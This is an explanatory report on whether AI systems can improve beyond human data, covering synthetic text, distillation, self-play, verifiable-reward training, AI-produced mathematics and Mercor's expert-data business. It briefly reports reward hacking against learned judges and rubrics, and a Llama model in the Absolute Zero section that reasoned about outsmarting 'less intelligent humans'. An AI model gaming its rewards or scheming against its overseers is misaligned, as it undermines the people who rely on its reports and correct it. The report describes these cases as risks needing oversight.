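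Developers already use a simpler form of rearrangement on a huge scale. They have a model reword web pages, which keeps the facts but changes the style and structure. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) cites a pretraining dataset in which 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. Tramel estimates that generating the synthetic tokens took about 15 per cent as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset.

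The lecture also describes a 2025 study in which Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand language models on different mixtures of text. Purely synthetic text was no better than ordinary web text, but a mixture of one third reworded text and two thirds web text let models reach the same performance five to ten times faster. Reworded text did no harm even in large proportions, but textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch did. This fits Microsoft's experience with its Phi models. Microsoft trained an early version mainly on synthetic textbook-style text, then went back to mixing in web pages for later ones.

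The quality of the writer matters less than expected. BeyondWeb, a 2025 study by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference between training text from a 3-billion-parameter writer and from one of 8 billion. The writer with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text. This makes sense if the writer's job is mainly to reformat what people already wrote, rather than pass on its own abilities. Variety matters more, since text in a single style soon stopped helping, while a mixture of styles kept helping for much longer.

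In the BeyondWeb study, models trained with reworded web pages needed 23 billion tokens to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens of an older web dataset. Better selection of the original pages may account for part of that saving, so the figure may overstate the benefit of rewording alone. If a fivefold to tenfold saving held at full scale, it would offset about two to two and a half years of dataset growth at the rate seen up to 2024. Like the savings from better training methods, this would delay the shortage of human text, but models would still need it. Tramel calls synthetic data a multiplier on real data, not (yet) a replacement for it.

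### Copying a stronger model

Training a model on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. It can take little data and computing time. Yang and collaborators collected 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning that one of Google's Gemini models had written for each. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on this set for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 27 to 50 per cent.

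About half of the answers in the training set were wrong, so the student was evidently learning a way of working through a problem more than mathematics. Yang concludes that the student already had the ability after pretraining, and that the examples only brought it out.

Larger sets of examples bring a student's performance closer to its teacher's. DeepSeek used its R1 model as the teacher and trained a student on 800,000 examples. The student scored 73 per cent on the same contest, compared with 80 for R1, and 62 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72 for R1. A student can outperform its teacher if it also has other data, or if somebody removes the teacher's mistakes first, but then some of the improvement comes from the other data or the removal of mistakes.

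This kind of copying has become a diplomatic issue. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

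Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers everywhere do distil models. The dispute is over whose models they may distil and how much difference it makes. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

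Even if the American official is right, the episode is weak evidence about self-improvement. It would show that a company can cheaply reproduce much of what another company's model can do, but the leading company has no stronger model to copy. If every developer relied entirely on distillation, the followers would catch up with the leader and then no model would improve further. The same caution applies to any experiment in which a weak model improves by training on a strong one's output. Such experiments are common because a strong model is the most convenient source of good training text.

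A leading developer can still add new information to its synthetic data by requiring the text to pass a test that the model did not write. This is easiest with program code. Tramel describes an NVIDIA dataset of 340 billion tokens for which models reviewed programs, explained them and translated them from one programming language to another. Running a translated program shows whether it works. The result depends on how computers behave, so it may correct the model's mistakes. Automatic checks of this kind have also become a training method in their own right.

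### The closed-loop argument

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, January 2026) makes the stronger claim that a closed loop of self-training contains no signal that could improve the model. It argues that models of the current kind therefore cannot set off an intelligence explosion by learning from their own output. If that were right, dependence on outside data would limit how far these models could improve themselves, as well as how fast.

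Zenil describes the data for each new generation as a mixture,

αP + (1 − α)Q

where P is the true distribution, Q is the output of the current model, and α is the share of fresh data from P. An AI system that improves itself autonomously must eventually rely on its own output, the argument runs, so α must fall towards zero. Variety then shrinks, as it did in the bell curve that kept refitting itself, and the model's average drifts at random because nothing pulls it back. Using several models in place of one only slows this down, since the group as a whole is still learning from itself.

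The most general step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the new model learns about the world only through the old model's output, then

I(P; new model) ≤ I(P; old model)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. A photocopy of a photocopy cannot contain details that the first copy lost. For a model that does nothing but imitate random samples of its own writing, this is correct, and it explains why accumulation never made the bell curve better than its first fit.

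The argument is much weaker when extended to real AI development. Collapse does not follow just from α going to zero. In the bell curve example where data accumulated, the real share of the pool also went to zero, yet 98 per cent of the variance survived. Sample size also matters. If each generation replaced all of its data but drew twice as many samples as the one before, the expected loss of variance would never exceed about 2 per cent. Zenil's theorem on shrinking variety assumes a fixed number of samples, all from the latest model.

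A deeper problem is that having information is different from being able to use it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can play well just by knowing the rules. It takes computation to turn the information a system has into answers it can use. Yang's bootstrapped models learned almost entirely from a fixed collection of documents, yet they beat models trained repeatedly on only the original documents. This did not violate the inequality, because the collection contained more information than ordinary training had extracted.

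Zenil partly accepts this. The paper distinguishes a language model that predicts a program's output from a system that runs the program, and accepts that running it produces new knowledge, which is why it proposes combining neural networks with symbolic methods. But AI agents now routinely run programs, and developers train models on the results. Such a system no longer learns in a closed loop, even if its neural network is conventional.

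The paper also discusses AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. Zenil treats it as a special case, because the rules of a game determine exactly who won, while open-ended work has no perfect judge. But a model can improve without a perfect judge. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are right, and an imperfect judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 87 per cent of the accepted answers are right, and the next model can learn from those. With enough training, though, a model may find wrong answers that reliably pass. Zenil is right to worry about this, and it is a reason to expect gains to run out at some point, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

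When the theorems are applied to dependence on people, the weakest assumption may be that autonomy requires α to reach zero. Fresh data from outside the model need not come from a person. It could be a program's output, a measurement from a laboratory instrument or the speed of a new chip design. An AI system could collect such data without human help and keep α well above zero indefinitely. The theorems suggest that a self-improving system would have to keep collecting data from the world, which is a much looser requirement than needing new text from human writers.

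*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models from the same month as Zenil's paper, lists the limits of self-improvement through synthetic data among the open problems. Zenil's argument is most convincing for work such as writing essays or giving advice, where the only available judge is often a second model trained to predict human ratings. If developers stop collecting new human ratings and train the judge on its own verdicts, or on the output of the model it judges, both models can drift away from human judgment without anything in the loop revealing it.

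## Learning from tasks that a computer can check

A checker that never learns from the model cannot drift along with it. In chess, for example, the rules for checkmate stay the same however many games a program plays against itself. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, drop the requirement for a steady share of outside data and require only that a self-improving system can still be proved wrong by the world, a proof checker or an experiment. They add that models now produce proposals so easily that the bottleneck becomes deciding which ones to keep. Where a computer can make that decision, AI systems have gone well beyond the human examples they started from.

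### AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without using any human games. Its neural network took in a board position and produced p, a probability for each legal move, and v, a forecast of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

To choose a move, the program used p and v to guide a search of about 800 possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network would have picked unaided, so the share of the search that went to each move, written π, was an improved version of p. The program played both sides of the game this way until the rules gave a result, z. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

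(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term pulls the forecast towards what actually happened, and the sum, taken over all legal moves, pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's choices. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network something better to copy.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Transformer notes that AlphaZero had mastered chess after four hours. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, it won 155 and lost 6.

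In earlier work on AlphaGo Zero, a program that played only Go, DeepMind trained one network on expert games and another through self-play. The network trained on expert games played better at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day.

AlphaZero removed the need for human demonstrations but still depended on human engineering and hardware. People wrote the rules into a perfect, almost instantaneous simulator, designed the network and the search, and provided 5,000 specialised Google chips to generate the games. AlphaZero also improved only at playing. A stronger network produced better games to learn from, but AlphaZero did not redesign its own learning algorithm, and its progress eventually levelled off.

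### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Most uses of language have no clear rule for judging success, but some do. A maths problem may have a known answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts such tasks and an automatic checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training raises the average reward without anyone having to show the model how to reach an answer.

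*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure form of this approach. DeepSeek's engineers took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might restrict what the model would try. They rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following a required layout, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

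For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared them with one another. An answer with reward r received a score of

A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)

Training made answers with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Ignoring the layout reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a supply of tasks that the model gets right only some of the time.

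The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average for human contestants. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches without having been taught to by example.

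By the same figures, the training set held roughly 208,000 distinct questions, each with an answer or a set of tests. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and was weak at general writing. To turn it into a product, R1, DeepSeek went back to worked examples, including thousands in a natural conversational style. For helpfulness and safety, which no rule can score, it trained neural networks called reward models to score the answers.

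DeepSeek did not use these learned judges on the reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without doing the task better. Even on general questions, it used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking there too. The judges' reliability therefore limited how long DeepSeek could usefully train with them.

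### Absolute Zero

People still had to collect the questions that R1-Zero trained on. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write its own questions. The model alternates between proposing programming puzzles and trying to solve them, and training improves it at both.

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. For example, the program might return the second-largest number in a list. Given this program, the solver may have to work out the output for the list 4, 9, 7, or find a list that produces the output 7. In the third kind of puzzle, the solver is given several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

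A code executor, software that runs Python programs, checks the puzzles. The proposer does not have to supply the answer to its own puzzle, because the executor runs the program and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky components or give different results when run twice. The executor also checks the solver's answers. If the task is to find an input, it accepts any input that produces the right output. If the task is to write a program, it tests the program on examples withheld from the solver.

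The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver solves once in eight attempts, 0.5 for one it solves half the time, and nothing for one it never solves. The proposer therefore does best by setting the hardest puzzles that the solver can still occasionally solve. The process began from one trivial program that returned its input unchanged.

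Zhao and colleagues tested the method mainly on versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The table compares the resulting models with models that other groups trained from the same family. The coding score is the average percentage over three sets of problems, the mathematics score is the average percentage over six, and the overall score is the mean of the two.

| Model | Starting version | Curated training tasks | Coding | Maths | Overall |
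|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, no further training | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | General base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | Coder | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own assistant | – | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

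The coder version had the best overall score, and practice on programming puzzles alone raised its maths average by 15 points. But models that practised on curated maths problems were still better at maths, and the version that started from the general base model scored the same as the assistant Alibaba had already made by ordinary post-training.

Training the proposer to set good puzzles also mattered less than the design might suggest. When the researchers left it untrained and only prompted it for puzzles, the general version's overall score fell by just 1.4 points. Most of the benefit seems to have come from many varied puzzles and a reliable way to check answers.

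"Zero data" describes only this last phase of training. Every model in the experiment had already been pretrained on human text and code, and stronger starting models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model that was weak at mathematics gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a rival method that used curated tasks. While reasoning, the same Llama model wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training would still need oversight.

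### New abilities or more reliable ones

If this kind of training only brings out what pretraining put into a model, human text could remain a ceiling after all. Some of the same Tsinghua University researchers had made that case a month earlier. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, using a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, then

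pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A small k measures how reliably a model solves problems, and a large k measures how many it can solve at all. For example, a model might solve each of ten problems in 5 per cent of attempts before training. After training, it might solve seven of them in 80 per cent of attempts and never solve the other three.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
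| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. Trained models did clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the questions than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

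Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base models' success, although a model with 128 attempts may stumble on the right number. When the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held for programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. In distillation, by contrast, the student beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

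The experiments used open models of modest size and fairly short training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result, which they attributed to current methods exploring too little rather than to reinforcement learning itself. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA soon reported a counterexample. After more than 2,000 training steps on a wide range of tasks, their small model solved some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt.

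*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues for training with a curriculum, in which tasks are arranged by difficulty. Order could matter for a simple reason. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 answers will contain a success about 0.2 per cent of the time, so training almost never has anything to reinforce. If practice on easier problems first raises the success rate to one in 20, more than half of the batches will contain a success. The model can then learn something that was previously out of its reach in practice.

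The distinction between reliability and ability also breaks down in long tasks. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds more than once in three attempts. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can notice and repair some errors, but a model that merely became more reliable at familiar steps could produce results that its predecessor would never have reached. Yue and colleagues point out that typing at random would eventually produce any solution, so the relevant test is whether a model can find one in a realistic number of attempts.

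### Open problems in mathematics

Short contest problems are a poor test of whether AI can go beyond human data, because people already know the answers. Open research problems are a better test, and djbinder (2026) judges in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving them. As recently as mid-2025, the headline news was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had matched the world's best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

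On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, all from an unreleased model. A single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent fully solve the problem and another 27 per cent solve special cases. They very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21 per cent are counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for odd cases that break a conjecture.

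The most famous result came six weeks later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. A standard formula, Li(x), estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on the error,

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C. Up to a trillion, for example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes and the formula misses by 38,263, far less than the square root of a trillion, which is a million. Mathematicians had checked enormous numbers of cases but could not rule out a larger error further on.

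The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s for a similar problem about equations in finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts m times, there can be at most d/m solutions. But the method uses calculus to get repeated zeros, and nobody knew how to do the equivalent on whole numbers.

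In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the substitute is a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift imitates some of the effect of a repeated zero. Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two ideas worked together and had guided Claude to the full problem that resembled it. Claude then proposed that the chain should have about √X links for primes up to X, one of dozens of steps that astonished Alpöge. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

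According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), the explanation of the proof is over 250,000 pages long. Reading it at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take nearly a year and a half. Mathematicians could accept the proof within days because Alpöge and Claude had also written it in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

No human text contained this proof, so AI can find results beyond those in human text when a problem has a dependable checker. The models still drew heavily on human text. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick from his published work in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. People had also posed the problems and built much of the library of formal mathematics that Lean proofs rely on.

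Even the people involved can find it difficult to separate the human contribution from the machine's. In *Open Problems*, Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously supplied the core ideas, and it excluded one solution because the mathematicians could not tell which contributions were the AI's. The Riemann proof might not qualify either, because Alpöge helped find the approach. Most of OpenAI's October results needed much less human guidance.

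The results make the argument over pass@k less important for forecasting, because the finished systems solve problems that nobody had solved before, whatever reinforcement learning added. They do not settle the argument, since these models differ from the ones Yue and colleagues tested in size, pretraining and computing power as well as in reinforcement learning.

### Where checking is weak, slow or physical

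Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, so somebody has to compare the two. Leech and colleagues note that 42 per cent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, and that people had not yet made this comparison four days after the release. Comparing the statements takes much less work than checking a proof, but the work grows with the number of results.

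A correct proof may also be useless to a reader. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, quoted Melissa Lee of Monash University on a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects practical uses to follow once somebody, possibly an AI model, understands the new ideas. No program can judge an explanation as reliably as Lean checks a proof.

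Good problems may also become scarce. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate endless open questions, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but that hardly any of them would teach us much. The problem was simpler for Absolute Zero's proposer, because its reward measured only difficulty. A system that set its own research agenda would also need a way to identify which questions were worth answering, which a checker can't provide.

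In many fields the check is a physical experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reported that the models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, without using specialised biology models to generate the designs. In the main test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five target proteins. The company Onava made 322 of them in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets.

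Success varied greatly by target. Eighteen of the 35 hits were for one protein, IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (oaoage, 2026). In this test, the general model did not work alone, because specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped choose which candidates to test. The Chinese report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰網, 2026) compares the result with the 19 per cent that the specialised model RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper, though the two experiments used different sets of targets. GPT-6 did much better when it started from something that already worked. Of 182 redesigned antibody loops, 70 per cent bound.

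The 10.9 per cent is close to OpenAI's success rate in mathematics, where the model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems. But a failed proof uses only computing time, and a computer can check any proof that has a Lean version, whereas each failed protein had to be made and tested. R1-Zero received about 5.3 million marks during its training, over 16,000 times as many as GPT-6.2's small proteins received in the laboratory. Proteins that bind also still have to be tested for specificity, stability, biological activity and safety.

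Developers can replace some experiments with computed scores. On one such benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* had earlier called computed tests of protein models "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. A model trained heavily against such a score might well learn to design proteins that score well but don't work in practice.

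Physical checks limit how fast an AI can learn, however fast it thinks. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that self-driving cars took decades to develop, while AlphaZero took hours, because safety and practical constraints slow every round of learning. Better simulators or more efficient learners could reduce the number of rounds, but each remaining round would still take time.

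Parts of AI development are much closer to chess. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in neural networks, and also improved circuits for production chips. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He is probably right about program speed, which a computer can measure in seconds. But testing whether a new training method works at full scale can take months and a great many chips, and no program can reliably check whether the finished model gives good advice.

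## Mercor and the market in expert data

Developers cannot score legal advice or a marketing plan the way they score a maths problem, so they pay professionals to write down what a good answer must contain. They then train models against that description. Mercor, a San Francisco company that three 19-year-olds founded in 2023, is one of the largest suppliers of these professionals. It began as a recruitment site that used an AI interviewer to match overseas engineers with technology companies, but switched to supplying people to produce training data because so many AI developers asked for them.

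### From an expert's opinion to a score

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature that later reappeared as *你可能会是下個目標*. Two older companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, had hired thousands of people to write example answers for ChatGPT and rate its responses. According to Dzieza, this training produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming, where work can be checked automatically, was the exception, and AI companies set out to create similar tests for other professions.

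On a typical project, an expert writes a request that somebody might make to a chatbot at work, then a rubric, which is a detailed checklist for the ideal response. Someone also writes the ideal response, known as a "golden output", and sometimes an account of every step that led to it. Other workers review the rubrics or use them to grade chatbots' answers. On one project, each task took several hours.

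Suppose a lawyer asks whether a tenant can leave a five-year lease early, and lists ten criteria for grading the answer, such as finding the break clause and giving the correct notice period. An answer that meets seven of them scores 0.7. Another AI model can usually check a narrow criterion like the notice period, whereas the overall quality of an answer is a matter of opinion. The lawyer writes the rubric once, and the model in training can then attempt the task thousands of times. Rubrics are still open to reward hacking.

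Developers often want only tasks that their current model fails, which workers call "stumpers". These can be hard to find because the tasks a model fails aren't always the ones people find difficult. A model that solves advanced physics problems may still produce a route that involves changing between train lines that don't connect.

### Simulated workplaces

Much professional work involves searching through files and messages rather than answering a single question. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants, bankers or lawyers plays the staff of an imaginary firm. They get email accounts, calendars and a chat application, and write a hundred or more documents about a project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. A second team then looks for tasks based on this material that a model fails, and writes rubrics for them.

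Mercor used the same approach for a benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (2026), which has 10 worlds in investment banking, 11 in management consulting and 12 in law. In one consulting world, consultants are helping a wellness company decide which countries to expand into. One expert played the customer in each project. A later benchmark, *APEX-Accounting* (2026), includes a small law firm that is closing its December accounts and must track money it holds in trust for clients.

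Most *APEX-Agents* tasks ask for a written answer. In the version that *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes, an AI judge checks the answer and any files the agent changed against each criterion. The score is the share of criteria met, but the agent passes only if it meets them all. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would pass only 36 per cent of the time.

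An environment built from working software depends less on a judge's reading. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor agreed in July 2026 to buy Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor's chief executive had backed. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. A copy of an accounting program responds to every action, so an agent that enters an invoice incorrectly will see the wrong balance and can try to correct it. A program can then check the accounts themselves instead of the agent's description of them. Engineers can also create new tasks by changing the data in the software, without having a team write another hundred documents, but somebody still has to know what the correct accounts look like.

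### What developers pay

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About $560 million, or 91 per cent, came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

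Mercor passes about two-thirds of its gross revenue on to its contractors, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The summary also gives an annualised revenue of $2 billion for June. The research firm Sacra estimates that this had reached $3 billion by the end of October. Annualised revenue projects a recent period over a whole year, so Mercor has not yet received $3 billion.

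On 10 November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. In the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), also describes a network of more than five million experts. Far fewer are working at any time; Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week.

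Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed on its website to pay experts an average of $86 an hour and a total of about $2 million a day. These figures imply about 163,000 hours of work a week, the equivalent of about 4,000 full-time jobs, which is a small workforce for the industry's leading supplier of expertise. The real number of hours may be higher, because many people earn far less than $86 an hour. About 5,000 people worked on a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour to label the contents of Instagram videos. Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and invited thousands of them to do the same work for $16 an hour. By contrast, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

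Apart from Sacra's estimate, nearly all these numbers come from Mercor's website, its announcements or documents about its finances. The financial documents are probably the most reliable, since they include the company's dependence on a few customers, which is an awkward fact for a company seeking investment.

Mercor is not the only large company in this market. Surge AI was worth $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Estimates for the whole market are rougher. Online Journalism Awards' *The invisible labor of AI* gives an estimate of $10 billion a year for the cost of the data and workers that Mercor supplies. That is more than three times Mercor's highest reported revenue, but it might be about right for the whole industry.

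AI companies spend far more on compute than on outside data, but Transformer points out that some of that compute goes into producing data. By some guesses the share is around 20 per cent, which would be billions of dollars for each company. If so, leading developers may already spend more on making data with their own chips than on buying it from firms like Mercor.

Developers' spending on data is also a poor measure of how much of it came from people. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people for writing the text behind 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Developers almost never paid these writers. Even on conservative assumptions, paying them would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model in every case, and 300 times as much for GPT-4.

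### Irreplaceable, or cheap enough to keep buying

Mercor's growth could mean that AI development needs human experts. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve, because every job will need its own agents. Mercor has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells that knowledge, but there is certainly a lot of work that AI developers have not yet turned into tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with the 18,797 tasks in American occupations and finds that they cover 924. The map shows what public benchmarks test, though, and a model can be good at a job that no benchmark covers.

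Some people outside the business also expect demand to last. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work to become competent in each field. Even companies that can copy a stronger model may be willing to pay for experts. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers.

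Trajectory Labs relies on specialists in attacking AI systems, and the company's Peter McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Companies can't yet get around this shortage by recording experts at work, because the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre thinks this may eventually change, but warns that anyone who builds environments too quickly will "just produce slop". He profits from the demand for environments, but a supplier has little reason to advertise that it can't expand quickly. His account is good evidence that a shortage of experts limits the speed of this work today, though it doesn't show that no AI system could replace them.

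The growth could also be happening because expert data costs little relative to compute. Consider a developer that spends $20 billion on compute and could spend another $1 billion on expert data. The purchase is worthwhile if it makes the compute more than 5 per cent more valuable. The developer might well buy the data even if AI systems could produce something nearly as good. Rising sales therefore cannot show whether experts are indispensable. Their low share of spending cannot show this either, since a chip factory may spend little on water and still be unable to run without it.

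Mercor may also have grown partly by winning business that would have gone to its rivals. Developers switch suppliers, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

Demand for a particular skill can fall after developers have bought a lot of it. One worker Dzieza interviewed, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had found steady work writing rubrics for a year. Late in 2025 the models became difficult to stump, even with obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and the linguist went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one at best. Everyone else on the project had the same experience, and the project ended. The new listings were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

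Developers may therefore need any one kind of expert only temporarily, even as they continue to need experts in general. The linguist's experience also fits Davidson's view that data quality is harder to improve once it reaches expert level. If models run out of professions to learn from, or learn new ones from a few examples, the market could shrink quickly. Davidson expects developers to get past the data shortage in any case, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way".

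Mercor's forecasts, as 茄子 reports them, are mixed evidence. Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to other businesses, though developers could still be spending more than they do now if total revenue grows enough. It also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 per cent in 2030. Contractors would then receive less than half of what customers pay. That would be surprising if experts were becoming the scarcest part of the business, but forecasts for investors tend to be optimistic about margins.

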